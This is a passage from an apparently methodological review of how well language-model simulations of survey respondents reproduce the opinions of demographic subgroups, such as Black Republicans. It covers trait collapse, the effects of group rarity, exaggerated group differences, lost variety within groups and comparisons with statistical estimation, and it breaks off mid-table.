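The contests were often close, with a median difference in similarity of only 0.023. One reason is that much of the error had nothing to do with the traits. The models' answers for an average American were already wrong by nearly as much as their answers for two-trait groups, and this general error carried over to every group. Adding two traits' errors counts it twice, so a fairer prediction subtracts it once:

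error for both traits = error for the first + error for the second − error for the average American.

With this correction, the models were still 80% to 95% of the way to collapse.

A second version of the test avoids the general error by comparing simulated answers only with one another. It adds the two shifts from the average American to each single trait and compares the sum with the shift for the combination. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum matched the combined shift better than either single shift did in only 9.3% of cases. Because of random variation, even a model that added the shifts perfectly would reach only 29.7%. This is probably the most convincing evidence that the model doesn't combine traits properly.

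Memorization could produce a similar pattern. Tables of opinion by a single trait are public, so a model might recall the one for Republicans and repeat it for Black Republicans. If so, the collapse should be strongest where the model's single-trait answers are most accurate, but it was equally strong whether those answers were accurate or inaccurate.

Adding a third trait made little difference. In the seven models tested, the sum of all three traits' errors was the best match for the three-trait group's errors in only 8% to 10% of cases. That figure would have been 67.2% if the models had added the errors perfectly, and 6.6% if they had collapsed the traits completely. In the remaining cases, at least 90% of the total, the group's errors looked most like those for one or two of its traits.

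### Race and religion drop out most often

A model that can use only one trait should keep the one that matters more. The eight models did so in 53% to 58% of the collapsed cases, compared with the 50% to 52% expected by chance. Together, the five models with complete data kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its real importance warranted and religion 5 points less often, but kept gender 12.5 points more often. Race was underused even in the survey wave about racial issues.

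The pattern was strongest for minorities. GPT-4o-mini kept a persona's race or religion 19 to 23 points less often than it should have when the persona was Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist or Jewish. When the persona was White, it kept race 16 points too often. When two traits were paired, the model's answers usually reflected party more than race, but age more than party. Race is therefore the trait the model is most likely to drop for Black Republicans over 65.

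In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and in Mistral-7B, the shortfall for race comes mostly from the original training. The later training that turns a language model into a polite assistant might discourage generalisations about race, but Llama's shortfall was already 10.8 points before that training and changed by less than a point afterwards. Mistral's result was similar. The same comparison can't be run on GPT-5.5 or Claude by anyone outside the companies that make them.

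A model may contain information about how groups differ without that information affecting its answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compares the internal activity of Mistral-7B with real Pew answers for 169 groups defined by two traits. If groups with similar opinions also produce similar activity, the model represents the differences between groups to some extent. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity reached about 0.6 for age with party and for education with income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race with religion.

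Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani also trained a simple statistical model to predict survey answers from one small component of the network. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the language model's own answers, but they barely reflected how groups ranked on any particular question. Better access to the network's internal information might therefore improve the average without recovering the differences between groups.

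### Prompts that did not help

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use both traits. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried this, and also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning. The share of contests won by a single trait was:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| Told to combine both traits | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Told to reason step by step | 79.0% | 85.5% |

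Neither instruction helped GPT-4o-mini, and both made the collapse slightly worse in Claude Haiku 4.5. The single trait still dominated 75% to 83% of the time when, instead of asking for 1,000 people's answers at once, the researchers simulated one person at a time or read the probabilities of the answer letters. Reversing the order of the traits also had little effect, as the same trait dominated in 76% of cases for one model and 88% for another.

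Step-by-step reasoning can still make an estimate more accurate for other reasons. In Verasight's 2026 test with GPT-5.4, Morris and colleagues found that it reduced the average error for the whole public from about 8.0 points to 6.7. A lower overall error is therefore not evidence that a prompt has fixed how the model combines identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not test long backstories or interviews, which might work differently from a list of traits.

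### Real groups are nearly additive

The test of the models' errors assumes that real opinion is roughly additive, so the researchers made the same kind of comparison with real respondents. For each two-trait group with at least 100 respondents, they checked whether the sum of the two traits' differences from the public fitted the group's own difference better than the best single trait did. The sum fitted better in 44.4% of cases. Because of sampling noise, it would have fitted better in only 49.3% of cases even if opinion in groups of the same sizes were perfectly additive. For groups with at least 200 respondents, the figures were 47.8% and 52.5%.

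The differences were also close to additive in size, meaning that two traits together moved opinion about as far as the sum of their separate shifts. The average group showed no sign of an extra effect from the combination. Health researchers had found that additive effects explain most differences between groups, and this result extends the finding to American opinion.

The result is weaker evidence about Black Republicans in particular. Roughly thirty of them in a wave is far below the threshold of 100, so the test would usually exclude them. An average close to zero could also result from positive interactions in some groups offsetting negative ones in others.

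Additive groups still become more distinctive as they gain traits, because each trait moves them further from the public. After correcting for sampling noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found an average squared distance from the public of 0.0082 for one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. The squared distance for three traits is 2.5 times that for one, which makes the ordinary distance about 1.6 times as large (√2.5). Three unrelated shifts of equal size would triple the squared distance, which is slightly more than the observed increase.

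A simulation that follows only one trait therefore misses more of what sets a group apart as the group becomes more specific. Based on the average figures, even a perfect estimate for one trait would capture less than half of the squared distance for a three-trait group.

### Two separate faults

Failing to add traits is not the models' only problem. A researcher can do the addition for them. For Black Republicans, this means asking the model about Black Americans, Republicans and the whole public, then adding the first two answers and subtracting the third. With GPT-4o-mini, this slightly raised the average error for two-trait groups, from 0.238 to 0.247 in total variation distance, because the single-trait answers were too inaccurate for addition to help.

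The researchers then did the same calculation with the survey's real single-trait distributions, and the error fell to 0.062, about a quarter of the model's. The models therefore misjudge the effect of each trait and also fail to combine the traits. The first problem currently accounts for nearly all the inaccuracy, but correcting it would make the second more important.

The 0.062 figure is slightly too favorable, however, because the members of each two-trait group also count in the single-trait figures. In the 2021 survey that Shor and colleagues used, White respondents were 87% of Republicans, so the average for all Republicans is mostly an average of White Republicans and contains much of the same sampling error as the White Republican average. The overlap hardly matters for Black Republicans, who were only 2.5% of Republicans.

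Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked this by calculating the single-trait figures from a random half of the respondents and comparing the predictions with the other half, which raised the error to 0.106. Some of the increase comes from the smaller benchmark rather than from removing the overlap. The real answers in the two halves differed by 0.134, so even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 0.134/√2, or 0.095, when compared with one half.

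The additive prediction was only slightly less accurate than a perfect one. If the errors are independent, so that their squares add, the remaining error is √(0.106² − 0.095²), or about 0.05. That includes both real interactions and sampling noise in the single-trait figures. This stricter result is still less than half the model's error, although addition no longer looks almost perfect, as it did with the overlap.

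Part of the model's error may come from changes in opinion, because the prompts didn't say that the questions dated from 2017 to 2021. This affects the comparison of 0.238 with 0.062 more than the finding about combinations, because a change shared by every group would be part of the general error.

### Whether rarer groups are simulated worse

Several researchers have reported that simulations get worse as groups get rarer. Shor and colleagues give Black Republicans as an example, but the figures in their draft don't support that claim very well. The figures come from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 30 policy questions. The last column gives the approximate noise floor for an evenly divided group.

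| Group | Respondents | Average error | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 points | 0.3 points |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 3.6 points |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 1.0 point |
| White independents | 3,803 | 16.5 points | 0.6 points |
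| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 points | 1.8 points |

The model did badly on Republicans of both races. Its error for Black Republicans was much larger than its error for everyone, but slightly smaller than for White Republicans, who are more than thirty times as numerous. Among Democrats and independents, it did somewhat worse on Black respondents, and those samples are large enough that noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

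The "majority" column in the same table is less favourable, with 0.5 for Black Republicans and 0.83 for White Republicans. The draft does not define this column, but it may show the share of policies on which the simulation correctly predicted which side the majority took. If so, the low figure for Black Republicans could reflect a real weakness, or the group could be so closely divided on many policies that a small error reverses the majority.

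Comparing the errors for subgroups with the error for the whole public is misleading, because subgroup errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. The subgroup errors would be larger even if rarity had no effect.

This problem affects Verasight's evidence too. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared GPT-4o-mini with 1,500 real respondents on approval of Donald Trump. The average error was 4 points for the public as a whole and 8 for subgroups. The model put disapproval among Black respondents at 85%, compared with 70% in the survey. Even if only 150 of the respondents were Black, the standard error of the survey figure would be about 4 points, so noise is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point gap. But the model's estimate for Hispanic respondents was off by only 4 points, which doesn't suggest that it is less accurate for minorities in general.

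Verasight sells surveys of people, and its later summary of this test was harsher than the original. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2026 that opinion among Hispanic and Black respondents had been off by roughly 15 points on average. In their new test, they found no simple relationship between rarity and error. Errors for racial and age groups were mostly below 10 points, compared with 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The largest errors were for the parties, which are among the largest groups in any poll.

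Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured rarity by dividing the number of people with two traits by the number expected if the traits were unrelated. This ratio is about 0.14 for the least typical combinations, such as Black Republicans and Republican atheists. These groups had the largest observed errors, but also small samples. After the researchers subtracted the expected noise, errors were no longer larger for rare groups, and were very slightly larger for typical ones.

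Their correction probably removes too much. For Republican atheists, it subtracts noise of 0.099 from an observed error of 0.277, leaving 0.178. But when a simulation is 28 points off, sampling noise narrows the observed gap almost as often as it widens it. If the errors on different questions are roughly normal, the better calculation is √(0.277² − 0.099²), or 0.26. For an average two-trait group, with an observed error of 0.238 and noise of about 0.06, the same calculation gives 0.23. The error for Republican atheists would still be about 3 points larger than for the average two-trait group.

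The researchers acknowledge that the subtraction is too large. They also ran a check without it and found almost no relationship between rarity and error among groups with at least 100 respondents. This is good evidence against a large general penalty, although most groups as rare as Black Republicans had too few respondents to be included.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models to write statements as a person with an assigned demographic trait and opinion. Some of the personas were "incongruous", such as a liberal who supports more military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion. The models succeeded 9.7 percentage points less often with incongruous personas than with other personas, and the gap was 16.6 points when the assigned trait was liberal or conservative.

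Liu and colleagues scored the statements against the assigned opinion, not against a small group's survey answers, so noise in small samples can't explain their result, though Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest it could explain earlier findings like this one. The model only had to express an opinion already stated in the prompt, so the result shows that a stereotype can override an explicit instruction, but not how inaccurate an estimate for a rare group will be. Liu and colleagues also tested old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 2.

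*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, estimate how demographic groups would rate the safety of chatbot conversations. The model's squared error rose as the groups became more specific, and generally as they became less common. Each conversation had just over 100 raters, so a group defined by several traits might have had only ten. If the wider group were evenly divided, even a perfect estimate of its opinion would have a mean squared error of 0.25/10 when compared with ten raters, equivalent to a typical miss of 16 points. The increase in error could therefore come partly from the small number of raters in each group.

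On present evidence, rarity by itself is a poor guide to how inaccurate a simulation will be. Party and race matter more, though unusual combinations of identities may reduce accuracy by a few additional points. One small survey can't establish whether this happens for a particular small group. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a subgroup with thirty respondents can't support a strong claim in either direction.

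### Predicting individual members

The argument about noise applies to estimates for groups, not to predictions for individuals. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of people's answers in every group. In a sample of thirty people, the observed accuracy on one question would typically differ from 70% by about 8 points, but it would still average 70% over many small groups. If individual accuracy were consistently lower in rare groups, small samples could not explain it.

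Differences in accuracy between groups could have causes other than a weakness in the model. People in an evenly divided group are harder to predict than people in a group where 80% agree. Some groups may also answer less consistently from one week to the next. Hou and Wang point out that without a repeat survey, accuracy figures reflect both these differences in consistency and the model's performance. A fair test would compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy of guessing each group's most common answer, and with how often members give the same answers when surveyed again.

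None of these studies reports how accurately models predict the opinions of individuals with particular combinations of traits. Shor and colleagues report individual accuracy between 60% and 72%, depending on the model, but only for the whole sample. Morris found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly predicted approval for about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump, but did not report results separately for rare groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that none of their four language models predicted individuals better than the best conventional method fitted to human data. It is still unknown whether individual predictions are worse for rare combinations.

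### Testing a newer model

The newest models in the Pew study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. The researchers ran them on only two of the 15 waves, one about local crime and personal worries and the other about science. The newer models were more accurate but no better at combining traits. GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but a single trait still won 79.1% of its contests and 77.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

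Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that the next release is unlikely to fix the problem. Two waves are weak evidence for a prediction about future models, and both companies have since released newer ones. No comparable test of the newer models appears to have been published, so anyone who uses them should run one.

This check needs no survey data if it compares simulated answers only with one another. Suppose a model estimates support for a policy at 40% for the public, 60% for Black Americans and 25% for Republicans. Adding both groups' differences from the public (+20 and −15 points) to the public's 40% gives 45% for Black Republicans. If the model's direct estimate for them is 27%, it is probably not using race.

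One run of each prompt is not enough, because repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini differed by about 12 points on average. If answers to a yes-or-no question vary that much, averaging 20 runs of each of the four prompts would reduce the standard deviation of the gap between 45% and 27% to about 5 points, which would make the 18-point gap clear. The researcher should repeat the check on many questions, because a real interaction could explain a large gap on any one of them. A model that passes may still be wrong about each trait separately, which the researcher can detect only by comparing its answers with those of real people.

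## Checking for stereotypes and lost variety

A simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups, making Republicans and Democrats look further apart than they are. It can also understate the disagreement within a group, making all Republicans look alike. Researchers often call both faults stereotyping, but exaggerating differences makes the estimate of a group's average wrong, while understating disagreement can leave the average right and still hide a large minority who disagree.

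### How the faults can cancel out

The overall spread of answers can look right even when a simulation has both faults. The *law of total variance* splits the variance of everyone's answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages,

with each group weighted by its size. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a political party from 0 to 100, and a simulation produces ratings for both:

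| | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 40 and 60 | 20 and 80 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 30 | 10 |
| Variance within groups | 900 | 100 |
| Variance between groups | 100 | 900 |
| Total variance | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of variance between groups | 10% | 90% |

In the simulated answers, the gap between the groups is three times too large, and the standard deviation within each group is a third of what it should be. A check on the whole sample would miss both errors because the overall average (50) and the overall variance are correct.

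Stereotyping and lost variety are harder to separate on a yes-or-no question, because the share *p* who say yes fixes the variance within a group at *p*(1 − *p*). A simulation that changes a group's support from 55% to 95% automatically makes the group look more united. Measuring variety separately from the average gives new information only when a question has three or more possible answers.

Both faults can also arise when a model always gives the most likely answer for a persona. If 55% of one group and 45% of another favour a policy, everyone simulated in the first group will favour it and nobody in the second will, so a 10-point gap becomes 100 points. If the real shares are instead 80% and 60%, everyone simulated in both groups will favour it, and a 20-point gap disappears.

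### Comparing the gaps between groups

To check for exaggerated differences, a researcher can divide the simulated gap between two groups by the real gap. In the example above, the ratio is 60/20 = 3. A ratio below 1 means the simulation makes the groups too similar, and a negative ratio means it puts them in the wrong order.

Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents in Pew's experiments tended to overstate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Some researchers call this kind of exaggeration *caricature*. Ku and colleagues cite CoMPosT, a 2023 method for measuring it, whose creators found caricature in simulations of minority groups.

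Chen and colleagues measured the exaggeration using questions from the GSS and the World Values Survey. For each trait, they compared the group most likely to answer at the high end of the scale with the group least likely to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median simulated gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. In half of the GSS comparisons, the model also picked the wrong group as the most likely to answer at the high end.

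They also calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variance that lies between groups (last row of the table above). Political views explained only about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variance in simulated answers. This was an extreme case, as the median excess on the GSS was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. η² rises both when the gaps between groups grow and when disagreement within them shrinks, so it can't be used to distinguish the two faults.

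Some of the apparent exaggeration is probably noise, because Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question, or about 14 in each of seven political categories. If 18% of every category had a great deal of confidence in banks, even a perfect simulator would typically show a gap of 20 points or more between the highest and lowest categories, and political views would appear to explain 3% to 6% of the variance. The real figures came from thousands of respondents, so they contain very little of this noise.

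But noise can't explain the largest errors. Real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points.

Noise in the real data distorts the ratio in the other direction. If two populations are both evenly split on a question, survey cells of 30 people from each would still differ by about 10 points on average. This noise makes the real gap look too large, which can hide exaggeration in the simulation. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting the sampling variance of both cells from the square of the observed gap.

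Other studies have found that models make groups too similar. *Necessary for What?* (2026) varied the personal information in prompts for two American surveys and found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes. The problem was worst for religion and ethnic origin, which fits the earlier finding that models often disregard a persona's religion and race.

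*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three models on questions from ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, crime and politics. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Unlike *Necessary for What?*, the paper found that models erased group differences in some of people's circumstances, such as their access to services.

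These mixed results rule out a simple correction, such as halving every simulated gap between groups. That would improve estimates where the model exaggerates differences but worsen them where it already makes groups too similar. In Ratto's tests, giving every group the survey's overall average was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group, even though this ignores all the real differences between groups.

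### Measuring disagreement within a cell

For answers on a numerical scale, the simplest measure of variety is the simulated standard deviation divided by the real one. In the party-rating example, this is 10/30, or 0.33. If the options have no natural order, a researcher can compare *entropy* instead:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share choosing each option. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all the options are equally popular. On the question about worrying over bills, high earners' answers of 12%, 43% and 45% have an entropy of 1.41. Simulated answers of 2%, 18% and 80% would have an entropy of 0.82, or 58% of the real variety. Reversing the real shares to 45%, 43% and 12% would leave the entropy at 1.41, so the right amount of variety doesn't mean that the answers are right.

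Researchers can detect a large loss of variety even in a group with few respondents. With 30 respondents whose answers are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 80% to 134% of the observed one. A simulated standard deviation at 25% of the observed one is therefore clearly too small, but one at 84% could be right. Researchers should calculate the simulated figure from individual answers, because averaging repeated runs for each persona removes some of the variety.

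The study of Singaporean opinion in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* found a loss of variety of about this size. GPT-5.4 received 14 traits for each of 2,012 World Values Survey respondents and answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times as each respondent. On average, the standard deviation of its answers was only 24% of that of the real answers.

The loss is greater when measured as variance. Squaring the ratio for each of the 19 ethics questions shows that, on average, only about 9% of the variance remained. The total simulated variance includes differences between groups, so the average variance within simulated groups can be no larger than that total.

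This was hard to see from the averages. When GPT-5.4 answered all the questions in a single call, its average for whether euthanasia is justifiable was 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.06 among real respondents. But the simulated answers had a standard deviation of 1.05, while the real ones had 3.17. Most simulated respondents were mildly against euthanasia, although real respondents were strongly divided.

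On eight questions, all the simulated respondents gave the same answer. For example, they all said that claiming benefits one isn't entitled to is never justified, while real respondents averaged 2.51 on the ten-point scale. The simulation kept the most variety on homosexuality, a contested issue in Singapore, with 70% of the real standard deviation.

Real answers also contain mistakes, which a simulation doesn't need to reproduce. A few careless respondents could explain much of the apparent disagreement about whether terrorism is justifiable, where the real average was 1.29, but probably not the wide disagreement about euthanasia.

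### Counting people with no opinion

A simulation should also reproduce the share of a cell that answers "don't know". Suppose 48% of a cell favour a policy, 32% oppose it and 20% don't know. A simulation with 60% in favour and 40% against has the right balance among people with an opinion, but it wrongly implies that everyone has one, and its total variation distance from the real answers is 20%.

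For a fair comparison, the researcher has to give the model the same "don't know" option that real respondents had. The researcher also needs to count refusals and unreadable replies separately, because they reflect problems with the model and not a lack of opinion in the group.

The Singapore study suggests that models can underuse answers like "hard to say", which respondents could give to each question about immigration. Every simulated respondent agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. Real respondents averaged 1.48 on a scale where 1 meant "hard to say" and 2 meant "agree", so many of them must have answered something other than "agree".

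### Comparing regression coefficients

Fitting the same regression to real and simulated answers shows whether each trait has the same effect in both when the other traits stay fixed. The regression uses the whole sample, so it can reveal a problem even when the cell of interest is too small to check directly.

In 2023, political scientists had GPT-3.5 Turbo play 7,530 ANES respondents and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The overall averages looked reasonable, but the simulated Democrats and Republicans rated parties and ideological groups more extremely than the real ones did, often by 10 to 20 points. Among Republicans, the exaggeration was especially large for Black Republicans.

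About 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly between the real and simulated data. Of those, 32% (roughly one in seven of all coefficients) had the opposite sign, meaning the simulation reversed the direction of a trait's effect.

Together, the two faults can badly mislead someone planning a real survey. The researchers considered a survey to test whether people's preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. The estimated increase was 7.8 points in the real data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and 12.5 points in the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Someone relying on the simulated data would calculate that only 33 respondents were needed for a 99% chance of detecting the increase, when the real data put the number at about 300.

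A related check changes one trait in a persona and keeps the rest the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calls these changes *counterfactual swaps* and found that models' answers shifted with every demographic trait they received, including in ways the human data did not support. For a persona who is a Black Republican over 65, a researcher could change "Black" to "White" and compare the shift in the answer with the effect of race in a regression on real respondents. The regression has to include the persona's other traits, or its coefficient will measure something different from the swap.

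### Comparing whole respondents

A simulation can match a group's average answer to every question and still produce respondents unlike anyone in the group. Suppose half of a group supports both gun control and abortion rights, and the other half opposes both. A simulation that chose the two answers independently would show 50% support for each, but half of its respondents would support one and oppose the other.

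In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested for this by comparing complete sets of answers. They used 730 cells from the American part of the World Values Survey and 603 from the ANES, each with at least 100 real members. Six language models created 100 simulated respondents for each cell. Each simulated respondent answered 100 questions one at a time, with up to three of its earlier answers in the prompt.

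Kumagae and Kaneko then matched each real person to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. Their measure, the *respondent coverage gap*, is based on the real people with the poorest matches. Suppose 95% of real people can be matched to another real person who differs from them on no more than 25 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If matching 95% of them to simulated respondents means allowing up to 32 differences, the respondent coverage gap is 32/25 = 1.28. A simulation that covers people as well as another real sample would score 1.

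| Source of the matches | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the cell's real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, adjusted to the cell's real shares | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores how a person's opinions go together. But the separate draws used the cell's real answers, which the language models did not have. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the cell's real share for each answer, the models did better than the separate draws. So the models had captured something about how opinions go together, though less than the statistical model, a *Gaussian copula*, which reproduces the correlations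 between pairs of questions.

Reversing the comparison, to find the real person nearest to each simulated respondent rather than the simulated respondent nearest to each real person, shows how a simulation fails. For Llama-3.3-70B on the World Values Survey, the ratio for this reversed comparison was 0.72, which means the simulated respondents stayed close to typical people and left out those with less common combinations of views. For Qwen3.5-9B on the ANES, the ratio was 1.21, so some simulated respondents had combinations of views unlike those of any real person in the sample.

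Kumagae and Kaneko connect these patterns to two terms from a 2025 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. *Flattening* is when a simulation leaves out a group's variety, and *misportrayal* is when it represents the group wrongly. Both can produce a similar respondent coverage gap, so the ratio in the other direction helps distinguish them.

The Singapore study also found that GPT-5.4 failed to reproduce which opinions people tend to hold together. The study mapped the real and simulated answers separately, placing answers close together if the same people tended to choose them, and then rotated and resized the simulated map to fit the real one. On a scale from 0 for identical maps to 1 for no resemblance, the mismatch was between 0.47 and 0.61 for immigration and about 0.75 for ethics, compared with less than 0.001 for samples redrawn from the real respondents.

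A poor result on these tests is acceptable if the goal is only to estimate what share of a cell favours one policy, but it matters for questions about combinations of views, such as how many Black Republicans over 65 want both lower taxes and more spending on health care.

### Why some simulations look more varied

Not every study finds a large loss of variety. In the Taiwanese study by Ku and colleagues, answers from Qwen3.5, their most accurate language model, had a standard deviation that averaged 84% of that of the real answers. The figure was 72% for the random forest they used for comparison. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated groups in the Pew data were more varied than the real groups.

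The information in the prompt probably explains much of the difference between Taiwan and Singapore. The Taiwanese prompts included each person's other survey answers and the population's distribution of answers, while the Singaporean ones included only demographic traits. When Ku and colleagues fitted a regression to demographic traits alone, its predictions kept just 38% of the real standard deviation. Any method that predicts the most likely answer from a few traits, not just a language model, will tend to lose variety.

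More variety also doesn't always mean a better simulation. On the question about Taiwan's independence or unification with China, the standard deviation of Qwen3.5's answers was 12% larger than that of the real answers, and another model, gpt-oss, had one 24% larger. But as mentioned earlier, the language models got far fewer answers right on this question than the random forest, which kept only 69% of the real standard deviation, so some of the language models' extra variety was error.

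The 84% figure describes the whole Taiwanese sample, so it doesn't show that the model kept 84% of the variety within any particular group. The same figure could result from exaggerated differences between supporters of different parties combined with too little disagreement among supporters of the same party.

The readout format is a more likely explanation for the Pew data. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly asked the model for a group's whole distribution of answers at once. A model asked this way can spread the answers too evenly, even if it would give the same answer every time when playing one member of the group.

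Chen and colleagues asked the same models either for one answer per persona or for the probability of each option. They compared the results with the real distribution using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. On the GSS, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. Asking for probabilities brought the overall distribution much closer to the real one, but stereotypes remained because group membership still explained too much of the variance.

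The length of the answer scale seems to matter less. GPT-5.4 kept about 29% of the standard deviation on Singapore's three-point immigration questions and 22% on the ten-point ethics questions. In Taiwan, Qwen3.5 kept 95% on a four-point question about the government's handling of COVID-19 but 60% on one about trust in political parties. To settle this, researchers would need to ask one model the same questions about the same groups in every format, then measure the variance within each group.

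### What the remedies cost

One remedy for lost variety is to draw each simulated answer at random from the model's probabilities instead of always using the most likely answer. This makes predictions for individuals less accurate. If 70% of a group say yes, predicting "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time, while predicting "yes" for a random 70% of people is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. But the random draws reproduce the group's distribution, which matters more when estimating group opinion.

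Asking the model for probabilities has a different drawback, since smaller models often fail to give them in a usable form. On the World Values Survey, Chen and colleagues had to discard 85% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B did not have this problem. However, using a stronger model doesn't remove the stereotypes. When the models were asked for probabilities on the GSS, the median excess in η² was 10 percentage points for Sonnet and 6 for Haiku.

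Kumagae and Kaneko tried several ways to make the simulated respondents cover more of the real ones:

| Change | Effect on the respondent coverage gap | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Include all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers | Smaller for all six models on both surveys | Much longer prompts |
| Vary the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 | Changed by at most 0.033 for any model | Higher settings produced more respondents unlike real people |
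| Increase GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning | Smaller, mostly after the first increase | Respondents closer to typical people |
| Use a larger model | Smaller in three of four comparisons | Respondents closer to typical people |
| Simulate 10,000 people per cell instead of 100 | Fell from 1.20–1.27 to 1.09–1.13 for three models on the World Values Survey | A hundred times as many simulated respondents |

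None of these changes did as well as the Gaussian copula. If the trend for larger samples continued, the three models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents per cell to reach a gap of 1.

Ku and colleagues tested whether safety training causes the loss of variety by removing its effects from three models. The results were inconsistent:

| Model | Share of real standard deviation kept | Correct answers |
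|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Rose from 85% to 90% | Fell from 51.3% to 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Fell from 84% to 76% | Fell from 52.1% to 52.0% |
| Gemma3 | Fell from 67% to 45% | Fell from 47.6% to 45.4% |

Only gpt-oss gained variety, and it lost six percentage points of accuracy. Removing safety training is therefore not a dependable remedy.

Adjusting the simulated answers to match a cell's real shares worked for every model that Kumagae and Kaneko tested, but it requires knowing those shares. If they came from only thirty real respondents, the adjustment would copy that sample's error into the simulation. It would be impossible without any respondents.

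## Comparing simulation with statistical estimation on the same hidden groups

A simulation's faults matter less if the alternatives are worse. Someone estimating opinion in a small group can usually survey some real people, if only from neighbouring groups, so the useful comparison is between a simulation and a statistical model fitted to those people's responses. Few researchers have made this comparison. The most thorough attempt, published by Kim in November 2026, used the Korean media survey described earlier and withheld some cells from every method.

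### How the comparison worked

The Korea Media Panel Survey asks people which media and online services they use. Its 2024 wave had 8,675 respondents aged ten or over. Kim sorted them into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands, and treated each cell's weighted share of users in the full survey as the truth. He then drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and gave every method the same samples. Hou and Wang also recommend comparing estimators at equal survey budgets.

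The main results cover streaming video, YouTube, social networks, messaging apps, the metaverse and paid subscriptions. Two more questions, about AI services and short videos, were not asked in the 2023 wave, and some of the methods needed data from that wave.

The simulated answers came from an earlier study, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026), in which two language models each answered as about 8,000 personas with life stories and hobbies as well as demographic traits. The models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and K-EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG. Simulating 8,000 people with Gemini cost about $25.

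Kim ran the comparison under three conditions. In the first, the samples could include people from every cell. In the second, he removed everyone in each of the 14 cells in turn and scored only the estimate for the missing cell. In the third, he gave the methods answers from 2024 and scored their estimates against the 2025 survey.

He used a strict rule to declare a winner. For each pair of methods, he calculated the difference in average error in each of the 200 samples and dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of these differences. One method beat the other only if all the remaining differences favoured it, and he treated the win as practically important only if the average difference was at least 1 percentage point. A method that did better in 185 of the 200 samples would not count as a winner, even though it was clearly better on average, so "no winner" doesn't mean that two methods are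 equally accurate.

Kim registered the methods and the rule in advance, but his predictions were not blind, because he had already worked with the same data and run a trial with samples of 100. Only one of his seven predictions held up completely, so he had learned little from the trial about how the full comparison would turn out.

### When every cell can have respondents

The table gives each method's average error in percentage points when nothing was hidden. The simulation results are from K-EXAONE, and Gemini's were similar.

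| Method | Information besides the current sample | 50 people | 100 people | 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average for every cell | None | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| Direct estimate | None | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
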